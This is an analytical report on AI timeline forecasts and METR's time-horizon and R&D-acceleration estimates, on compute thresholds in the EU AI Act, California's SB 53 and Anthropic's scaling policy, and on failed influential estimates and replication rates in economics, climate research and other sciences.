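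The authors' main reason for an accelerating curve was conceptual. They argued that if AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite at some point. They also thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one day to two. The critic doubted both arguments. Because METR requires a fixed success rate, even an AI better than any person might have a finite horizon, as the authors had conceded in their write-up. The critic objected to the second argument because AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. METR's tasks are too short to settle that dispute.

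The shape of the past trend doesn't settle the forecast. One critic fitted two accelerating curves, each with three constants, to METR's time-horizon data. Both matched the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

### Automated research and unused fits

The model added a speed-up from AI helping with AI research to either curve, so even its "exponential" version accelerated. The formula for this speed-up had the right speed for the present but the wrong change over time. When the critic ran it backwards, it implied that research in 2025 was going about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated a gain of 3–30%.

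The authors answered some of this by pointing out that they preferred their second version, which begins with the date when AI reaches the level of the best human on METR's RE-Bench tasks. Their write-up shows an S-shaped curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation does not use it. Instead, each forecaster entered a range of dates by hand, and one of these ranges peaked before the fitted curve's 80% interval began. Lifland replied that the fit had informed the estimates. The authors also had to guess the fitted curve's ceiling, because the scores were too low to show where they would level off.

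Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication, agreed to drop one argument for the accelerating curve, and gave the 10% a range in an updated model. He also accepted that a widely shared graph of horizons rising steeply was not typical of the model's output. He still disagreed with the critic about methods. The critique shows that the date came mainly from the forecasters' views about acceleration, which METR's data neither supported nor contradicted, but it does not show that 2027 was a bad guess.

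### The revised model

The team replaced the model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) identifies two mistakes in the old one. The old model ignored diminishing returns, meaning that each software improvement tends to take more research than the last, and it had a bug in how it interpolated AI's contribution to research between the present and the arrival of the superhuman coder.

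With Lifland's median settings, the old model gave January 2027 on the superexponential curve and September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model gives December 2031. The five-year difference from the earlier date breaks down roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
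| Research also needs compute for experiments | 1 year |
| Updated estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years came from horizons growing more slowly than expected. The team acknowledges that its modelling changes had a larger effect than the new evidence, and that many inputs are still intuitive guesses.

The model still relied on time horizons, and its dates still depended heavily on the choice of curve. Kokotajlo's settings gave 2029 for an *automated coder*, an AI that can replace a company's whole programming staff, which is a slightly lower bar than a superhuman coder. Switching to a purely exponential trend moved the date to 2034, and using the recent doubling time of about four months with that trend moved it back to 2030. Kokotajlo and Lifland then both adjusted the model's output by hand, mostly towards later dates, to allow for errors they had not found.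 Lifland had done the same in 2025, when his own median for a superhuman coder was 2030 and the model gave December 2028.

### Forecasts through 2026

Over the next eleven months, the forecasts moved most of the way back. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

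Later in 2026, the team added AI company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers as alternatives to time horizons. An advantage of the speed-up measure is that forecasters disagree less about its threshold. In the simplest version of this method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made coding twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that full automation corresponded to a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain takes about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19.

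The starting value matters here, unlike on the superexponential curve. A METR study had measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With a starting value of 1.2, it would take 33 months. Much of the evidence for faster growth came from surveys in which Anthropic's employees judged their own productivity. Kokotajlo became more confident because all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasters would be.

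The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This is a higher bar than an automated coder, and is met when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Whose forecast | Date |
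|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Model, Lifland's settings | January 2027 or September 2028 |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder | Model, Lifland's settings | December 2031 |
| December 2025 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo | 2031 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the update's authors | 2027 |

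The reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR also guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

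Lifland and colleagues combined these figures into a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 (1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9). They calculated that this was five months ahead of the original AI 2027 scenario. The same calculation gives 2.5 with METR's highest alternative figure, 2.9, but only 1.08 with its lowest, 1.1, which would hardly justify an earlier forecast. If AI accounts for half of the acceleration instead of 80%, the central estimate falls from about 1.7 to 1.45.

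The earlier models relied on guesses about the feedback from AI to AI research, so this new evidence about it deserves weight. But the update moved every author's forecast to the same year based on one fitted change in slope at one company and one subjective percentage. The public version of METR's report also omits the evidence for its conclusion that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change in slope.

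## What laws and company safety policies take from the fits

A rule needs a fixed trigger, and changing it takes a new law or at least a new version of a policy, whereas a forecaster can change a date as soon as better data arrive. The best-known AI laws are triggered by an amount of training compute. Anthropic's safety policy also has a trigger that depends on a trend, the rate at which its models are improving.

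### Compute thresholds in the EU and the United States

The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can add models that used less compute. The Commission can also change the threshold by a simpler procedure than passing a new law.

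Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Legislators amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says they mainly gained time.

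In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold and counts fine-tuning as well as the first training run. Developers of models above the threshold must report critical safety incidents, and those with large revenues must also publish a safety framework. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model.

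### Which part of the scaling law a threshold needs

The argument for these thresholds is that more training compute lowers the loss, models with lower loss can do more, and models that can do more can cause more harm. The first step is the best supported. For that step, a threshold requires only that models trained with more compute are generally more capable than models trained with less, provided that developers used similar methods. That would be true whether the scaling exponent was 0.05 or 0.06.

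Even the large errors in published scaling laws would hardly matter for a compute threshold. Following the 2020 OpenAI scaling law wasted no more than about half of the compute used to train GPT-3 and Gopher. A regulator who had set a threshold using those models would therefore have been wrong by a factor of about two at most, which is small for a rule written in powers of ten.

But the scaling law is no basis for choosing a threshold. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, going from the European threshold to the American one lowers the predicted loss from 1.91 to 1.88. The curve is smooth over that range, with no sign that danger begins at either point. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, notes that none of the policies justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over a smaller or larger number.

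### How efficiency gains weaken a fixed threshold

A compute threshold also stops matching the capability it was set for, because algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach that capability every year. Suppose a model needed exactly 10²⁵ FLOP when the AI Act became law. The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match that model later, at three of the published rates of algorithmic progress.

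| Efficiency gain per year | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (fixed data and model size) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.7 times (pretraining) | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| 10 times (all training) | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 10²¹ |

At the middle rate, a developer could match the original model after two years with a seventh of the compute and stay well below the threshold. At the highest rate, an equivalent model would need only 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the Commission's 2025 guidelines begin to treat a model as general-purpose. The four-year figures are probably too low, because some innovations save less compute in small training runs than in large ones. Still, even at the slowest rate, an equivalent model would fall below the threshold within the first year.

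Meanwhile, the threshold covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about 17 months, and less advanced developers follow. Regulators can't fix both problems by changing the threshold, because it would have to fall by a factor of 2.7 a year to keep covering models of the same ability and rise fivefold a year to keep covering only the largest models. After two years, those two thresholds would differ by a factor of about 180.

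### Hooker's objections and the first-filter defence

Hooker, a computer scientist, concludes that compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. She argues that better data, better training methods and extra computation while a model answers can all make it more capable without a matching rise in training compute. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. The rules she examined did not define precisely enough what compute to count, which matters when, for example, a developer trains a small model on text that a much larger one generated.

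Her most striking evidence is that small models often beat large ones on a public leaderboard. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many. However, these thresholds count compute, and small models often train on far more text. By the 6ND shortcut, training Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, while Falcon, with 3.5 trillion training tokens, took about 4 × 10²⁴, or about five times as much. A fivefold reduction in compute is still a large gain for models released within a year of each other, but it is much smaller than the parameter counts suggest.

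Hooker recommends replacing the fixed threshold with one that adjusts each year to a percentile of the models released, and combining it with a risk index made up of several measures. The percentile would keep the rule from covering a growing number of ordinary models. But if it were based on compute alone, the threshold would rise as developers used more compute, and models with the same dangerous abilities as earlier ones would fall below it sooner. The risk index is the more important half of her proposal because it would have to cover those models.

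Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended training compute thresholds in 2024 as a first filter. They agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and should not by itself determine which safeguards a model needs. But a developer can calculate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and it correlates with capability. No other measure they considered had all these advantages. They argue that crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer testing, and that the test results should determine what happens next.

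This addresses Hooker's point about unpredictable abilities, because a filter can be used without predicting which abilities a model will have. If a harmless model is caught, the result is some unnecessary testing. Efficiency gains remain a problem, since a model that falls below the threshold may never be tested. The European rule handles this better than the Californian one, because the Commission can designate a smaller model, whereas SB 53's definition excludes any model below 10²⁶ operations, however capable it is.

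### From fixed numbers to trends

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written for governments by an expert panel chaired by Yoshua Bengio, considers it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate sharply. It also warns that tests before release do not reliably show how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The report is advisory, so a wrong trend could mislead its readers but would not trigger or remove any legal duty.

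Company policies can go further. They also matter more in the United States than they otherwise would, because the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" in its evaluations. In October 2024, the company reported on its policy page that it could not make confident predictions over that buffer with its techniques, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

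### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for the automation of AI research. A company whose AI does much of its research might develop other dangerous abilities very quickly. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically. The second route has two main conditions:

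- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest such rate it has observed over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute, so that a continuing trend would probably bring still greater acceleration.

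Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one year. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

If compute still grows only threefold, efficiency has to supply the other factor of 27. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, researchers would have to make three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one. More generally, if compute normally grows by a factor of c a year and efficiency by a factor of a, algorithmic progress has to go

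2 + (log c / log a)

times as fast. With fivefold growth in compute, the result is 2.7 if efficiency normally improves tenfold a year, 3.6 if it improves 2.7-fold and 5.4 if it improves 1.6-fold. The same observed doubling therefore implies very different amounts of help from AI, depending on which estimate of past algorithmic progress is right.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends this calculation. She assumes that algorithmic progress is two to three times as fast as before and depends about equally on researchers' work and compute for experiments. If compute for experiments does not speed up, researchers' work has to increase by the square of that two- to threefold factor, or four to nine times. She guesses a tenfold speed-up after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold.

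That agreement is weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared later.

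### METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up

The November 2026 METR study that moved the AI 2027 team's forecasts was much more thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

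The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests into one score. METR fitted one line to the scores from before October 2025 and a steeper line to the later scores. The next table shows what different analyses would mean in the policy's example, where ordinary progress is ninefold a year.

| Analysis | Speed-up | Growth in effective compute per year |
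|---|---|---|
| METR's lowest alternative | 1.1 | 11 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 22 times |
| METR's central estimate | 1.9 | 65 times |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2.0 | 81 times |
| METR's highest alternative | 2.9 | 585 times |

The central estimate's 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes the threshold, so we can't tell from the public scores whether Anthropic has crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks it has. Anthropic's August risk report had put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the private version. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish that from 2. In its review of the risk report, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers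 involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

Applying the threshold also requires judging what caused the acceleration. METR's guess that about 80% of the acceleration comes from AI applies only to the current pace, because METR thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a different explanation. On Epoch AI's public index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore come from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had adopted earlier, with little contribution from AI researchers. This would also help explain why METR's estimate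 falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. METR itself suggested two other reasons, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic could meet the first condition and fail the second. The February 2026 version of the policy used 2018 to 2024 as its baseline and referred to compressing two years of that progress into one. Progress was slower in that period, so the whole industry may have come close to doubling the baseline pace when reasoning models appeared, before AI did much of the research.

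The shape of the trend is also disputed. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the data fitted quite well to a single jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support a single jump with no lasting acceleration. He argues that unreleased models rule this out, and that including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Much of the argument therefore depends on a few points at the end of the line, as it did in METR's recent time-horizon trends.

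METR saw evidence that might settle some of this, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said publishing this material could speed up other developers.

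METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full report might not have settled the matter. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Outsiders found the mistake in the Chinchilla fit because they could recover the data from a published graph, but they have no similar way to check METR's conclusions about causes.

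### Acting on what a company expects

Anthropic changed its position within about two weeks, in successive versions of the filing for its stock market listing. On 26 October, it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In the 2 November amendment, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction.

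There is good reason to act on expectations, because a rule that waited for a clear break in the trend could take effect too late. Test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has finished, and Anthropic admitted in its 2 November filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

A false alarm would also do limited harm. Anthropic does not have to pause if the threshold is met. It plans to log all critical AI development and search the logs for threats, carry out ambitious security projects, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish reports for outside review. These measures would be useful even if the acceleration turned out to be 1.4-fold. The policy recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them alone.

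But a threshold based on expectations is harder to check. The filing does not name the future models, say how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or give a date, so outsiders have no published prediction to compare with the results.

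## Influential estimates that failed in other sciences, and how often this happens

Influential estimates in economics and climate research have also failed after governments or central banks began using them. In two well-known cases, outsiders obtained the data and found what had gone wrong. Their work lets us determine how large each error was, how long it lasted, and whether the policy depended on the exact number.

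### Public debt and economic growth

In 2010, when many governments were borrowing heavily after the financial crisis, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*. For 20 advanced economies, they sorted each year from 1946 to 2009 into one of four groups by the country's public debt relative to GDP (its yearly output), then averaged economic growth in each group. Growth averaged 2.8% a year when debt was between 60% and 90% of GDP, and −0.1% when it was higher.

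Policymakers soon cited the result. Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which the US House of Representatives passed, called it "conclusive empirical evidence" and gave no other evidence on how high debt affects growth. George Osborne, the British finance minister, and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's top economic official, also cited it often.

*Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) recalculated the −0.1% as 2.2% and identified three main problems. A spreadsheet formula stopped five rows early, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The analysis also omitted the first years after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when all three had high debt, but kept those years for the United States, whose economy was mostly shrinking. Finally, every country had the same weight in the average, whether it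 spent one year or 19 in the high-debt group.

Herndon and colleagues calculated what each problem does alone and in combination:

| Problems included | Average growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet error | 1.9% |
| Omitted years | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country | 1.9% |
| Spreadsheet error and omitted years | 1.7% |
| Spreadsheet error and equal weights | 1.4% |
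| Omitted years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and a copying error | −0.1% |

Each problem alone lowers the average by only 0.3 points, but together they lower it by 2.2 because of New Zealand. It had five years of high debt, with average growth of 2.6%, but the omissions left only 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Somebody then miscopied this figure as −7.9%. The spreadsheet error had reduced the group to seven countries, so that single year made up a seventh of the average. Replacing it with New Zealand's five-year average raises the result from −0.1% to 1.4%.

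Reinhart and Rogoff (2013), in a reply to their critics, admitted the spreadsheet error but denied the other two charges. They said they had relied on medians, which outliers affect less, and that their longer 2012 paper had already put average growth at 2.3%. They also defended equal weighting as normal practice. Herndon and colleagues partly concede this point, since growth in one year resembles growth in the next, so 19 years of British data may not deserve 19 times the weight of one year from New Zealand.

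The reply is less convincing on how robust the result was. In *Errata*, a formal correction, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) fixed the spreadsheet, restored the missing years and kept their own weighting. Average growth in the high-debt group was then 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on which of two historical series they used for New Zealand, so the choice of data for one small country could still double the average. The median, which they preferred, rose from 1.6% to 1.9% or 2.5%.

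The working paper appeared in January 2010, and the critique followed more than three years later, in April 2013. Reinhart and Rogoff had put their debt data online, but not the exact series, years and methods used for the averages, and Herndon and colleagues could not reproduce the result from what was public. They received the working spreadsheet on 4 April and posted their critique eleven days later.

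The paper was useful to politicians because it showed growth dropping sharply once public debt passed 90% of GDP, which suggested a limit that governments should not cross. The drop is much smaller in the recalculated data, where growth is 1.0 point lower above 90% than between 60% and 90%, instead of the published 2.9 points. From 2000 to 2009, growth was slightly higher above 90%. Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, says the two economists never claimed a sharp break, and that they compared the 90% line to a speed limit a few months after the paper came out. But the paper also reported "no obvious link" between debt and growth below that level, which readers could easily take to mean a break.

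A weaker claim, that heavily indebted countries tend to grow more slowly, has held up better. Reinhart and Rogoff quote the International Monetary Fund's summary of later research, which found that when debt is above about 95% of GDP, a further ten percentage points of debt is associated with annual growth 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points lower. This decline is gradual, and the association doesn't show how much debt slows growth and how much slow growth raises debt. A government deciding whether to cut spending needs to know that more than any of the averages.

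### Climate damage and the central banks

In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They estimated how past changes in temperature and rainfall had affected growth in regions within countries, and allowed each change to keep affecting output for several years. They projected that world income would be 19% lower by the middle of the century than it would be without further climate change. With high emissions, the loss would reach 62% by 2100, about three times what earlier studies had found.

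Seven months later, the estimate was in the scenarios that central banks use to test how banks would cope with climate change. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes these scenarios and adopted the new *damage function*, the formula that converts changes in climate into lost output (NGFS, 2024). Estimated losses from gradual climate change in 2050 rose by a factor of two to four. Total losses, including the cost of cutting emissions, rose from 2–5% of world GDP to 7–15%. NGFS did warn users that the confidence interval was wide.

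Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang found the mistake by repeating the analysis with one country removed at a time. Removing almost any country made little difference, but removing Uzbekistan cut the projected loss from 19% to 6% in 2050 and from 62% to 23% in 2100, according to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*. In the data, Uzbekistan's economy shrank by almost 90% in 2000, and some of its regions grew by more than 90% in 2010. World Bank figures for the country's growth over the past 40 years range from -0.2% to 7.7%.

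PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains the first jump. The figures for 1995 to 1999 used market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices, and the data from 2000 onwards came from a different source, so the series broke between 1999 and 2000. Extreme values like these can dominate a fit that minimises squared errors, because one miss of 90 percentage points counts as much as 900 misses of 3 points.

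The size of the error is still in dispute. The Potsdam researchers corrected the data, removed growth rates that spanned two data sources, and added a control for long-run economic trends. Their central estimate fell only from 18.8% to 17.4%. Hsiang objected that they had changed the method as well as the data, and compared this to changing an experiment to get the answer one wants. Better controls for bad data are reasonable in themselves, and the Potsdam Institute reports that the new version depends less on Uzbekistan. But the researchers chose these controls after seeing how the correction would change their result, so the 17.4% is weaker evidence than a figure from a method fixed in advance.

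The uncertainty changed more than the central estimate. Neighbouring regions tend to have good and bad years together, so they provide less independent information than the same number of unrelated regions would. Partly adjusting for this widened the likely range from 11–29% to 6–31%, and its lower end now equals the critics' figure. Christof Schötz, who had raised this problem in a second critique, told Retraction Watch (2025) that the adjustment misses strong links between distant regions in the same economic zone. He argues that a full correction would make the results statistically insignificant.

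The first critique appeared in August 2025, almost 16 months after the paper. The authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 because, according to the retraction notice, the changes were "too substantial for a correction". By then, other papers had cited it 168 times. One of the original reviewers had written that the results were so large they were hard to believe, but later approved the paper.

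The scenarios took longer to change than the paper. After the first critiques, NGFS told users that the authors' revision had "limited impacts on results". On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) advised users to take it into account, listed the outputs that did not depend on the paper, and announced an independent scientific advisory committee. NGFS promised a new method for the next scenarios, due at the end of 2026. If it keeps to that date, the current scenarios will have used the faulty damage function for about two years.

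The general case for cutting emissions probably didn't depend on the retracted estimate. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) puts yearly mid-century damages at about five times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C, down from six times in the original study. If the critics' 6% is right and damages in dollars shrink in proportion, they would still be about twice the cost. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* reports that the institute's own estimates, from different data, have the same sign and order of magnitude as the retracted ones.

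A bank that uses the scenarios to estimate its losses, however, needs the size of the damage and not only the sign. Figures of 6% and 19% agree in order of magnitude too, so EDHEC's argument doesn't help the bank choose between them. The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* (2026) recommends that banks draw on a pool of projections instead of a single study. Pooling would have limited the harm here, because the new estimate was far above the earlier ones.

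Somaiya and Holden (2026), in *Why is the economic impact of climate change so uncertain?*, find that estimating the economic damage from climate change adds more uncertainty than predicting the future climate does. AI forecasts have a similar weakness when they infer particular abilities from lower loss.

### How often findings replicate

These two cases are famous because the estimates failed, so they cannot show how common such failures are. Large replication projects are better evidence, since they pick published findings by a rule and test them again, usually with new data. Most count a replication as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

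The best-known project, the Open Science Collaboration's *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. The original studies had reported significant results in 97% of cases, but the replications did so in only 36%. In 2016, Colin Camerer and colleagues reported replications of 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals, and in 2018 they reported replications of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Both projects used larger samples than the original experiments.

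Timothy Errington and colleagues set out to repeat 193 cancer biology experiments from 53 papers. By 2021 they had repeated only 50, from 23 papers, partly because papers left out necessary details and some authors did not help.

The largest recent results come from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. In 2026, Andrew Tyner and colleagues reported attempts to replicate findings from 164 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018.

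| Project | Findings tested | Share that replicated | Effect size compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 100 psychology studies | 36% | 49% |
| Camerer and colleagues, 2016 | 18 economics experiments | 61% | 66% |
| Camerer and colleagues, 2018 | 21 social science experiments | 62% | 50% |
| Errington and colleagues | 50 cancer biology experiments | 46% | 15% |
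| Tyner and colleagues | 164 social science papers | 49% | 40% |

The projects define success and calculate average effect sizes in slightly different ways, so small differences between the rows mean little. A failed replication also doesn't prove the original finding wrong, since the replication can have faults too. Still, across very different fields, roughly half of the findings replicated, and the effects were usually much smaller in the replications.

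The last column is more useful for forecasting than the share that replicated, because forecasts depend on the size of an effect. The cause of the shrinkage is well understood. Many of the original studies were small, so their estimates varied a lot by chance, and journals preferred significant results. A small study usually reaches significance only if chance has made the effect look large, so the published estimates are too high on average.

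Reinhart and Rogoff's paper analysed historical data rather than running an experiment, so the closest comparison is with projects that reanalyse existing data. In *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (2024), Abel Brodeur and colleagues checked 110 recent papers from leading economics and political science journals. They could reproduce more than 85% of the results from the original authors' files, but they found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers, not counting trivial ones such as missing software packages. About 70% of the results held up when they made other reasonable choices in the analysis. Errors like the one in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet are therefore not rare, but most do not overturn the result.

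### Giving many teams the same data

When a replication with new data gets a different result, the difference can come from sampling error or from differences in method. "Many analysts" studies give many teams the same data and question, which isolates the error that comes from choices in the analysis.

Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published the first well-known study of this kind in 2018. They asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams estimated that darker-skinned players had between 0.89 and 2.93 times the odds of a red card that lighter-skinned players had, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the difference. The median is a reasonable summary of the results, but a reader who saw only one of the 29 estimates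 could have come away with a very different impression.

In a 2022 study by Nate Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams ran more than 1,200 statistical models. About a quarter showed a significant negative effect, about a sixth showed a significant positive one, and the rest showed no significant effect. The recorded differences in the teams' decisions explained less than 5% of the variation in the results.

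Maya Mathur and colleagues replied that the disagreement was mostly about statistical significance, because almost all of the estimated effects were tiny. Teams whose estimates are all close to zero agree on what matters for policy, even if some call the effect positive and others negative.

In finance, Albert Menkveld and colleagues gave 164 teams the same trading data and six hypotheses to test. They called the spread between the teams' estimates the "non-standard error" and found that it was about as large as the ordinary standard error. It was smaller for work that other researchers rated highly, and it shrank after the teams received feedback. The participants underestimated it.

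These studies used questions that the organisers had picked, perhaps because they expected disagreement. SCORE avoided that problem by sampling 100 published social science studies and having at least five analysts re-examine one claim from each. Balázs Aczel and colleagues reported that 74% of the reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the original paper, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% reached the opposite conclusion. But only 34% gave nearly the same effect size, rising to 57% with a margin four times as wide. So reasonable analysts usually agree about the direction of an effect, but often not about its size.

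### Failed findings stay in use

Researchers do not reliably stop citing a finding after it fails to replicate. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy's *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021) examined papers from the Open Science Collaboration's replication project and two by Camerer and colleagues. Papers that failed to replicate had, on average, 153 more citations than those that replicated. Only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to more interesting results.

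The first of these findings is less certain than the title suggests. Citation counts are very uneven, so a few famous papers can largely determine an average, and Camerer and colleagues' two projects contribute only 39 papers in total. The comparison also cannot show that being wrong attracts citations, because surprising results may be both more popular and less likely to be true.

Later work supports the claim that failed replications have little effect on citations. In 2022, Paul von Hippel compared citations before and after replication for 98 of the psychology papers. Failed replications reduced citations by only 5% to 9% relative to successful ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication.

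Old figures persist in AI research too, as OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time did.

### Machine learning's own record

Machine learning has fewer replication projects of this kind, but its record is also mixed. Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers from their descriptions alone, without the authors' code, and reported in 2019 that he had succeeded with 63.5% of them. A failure in his study may mean only that the paper was unclear.

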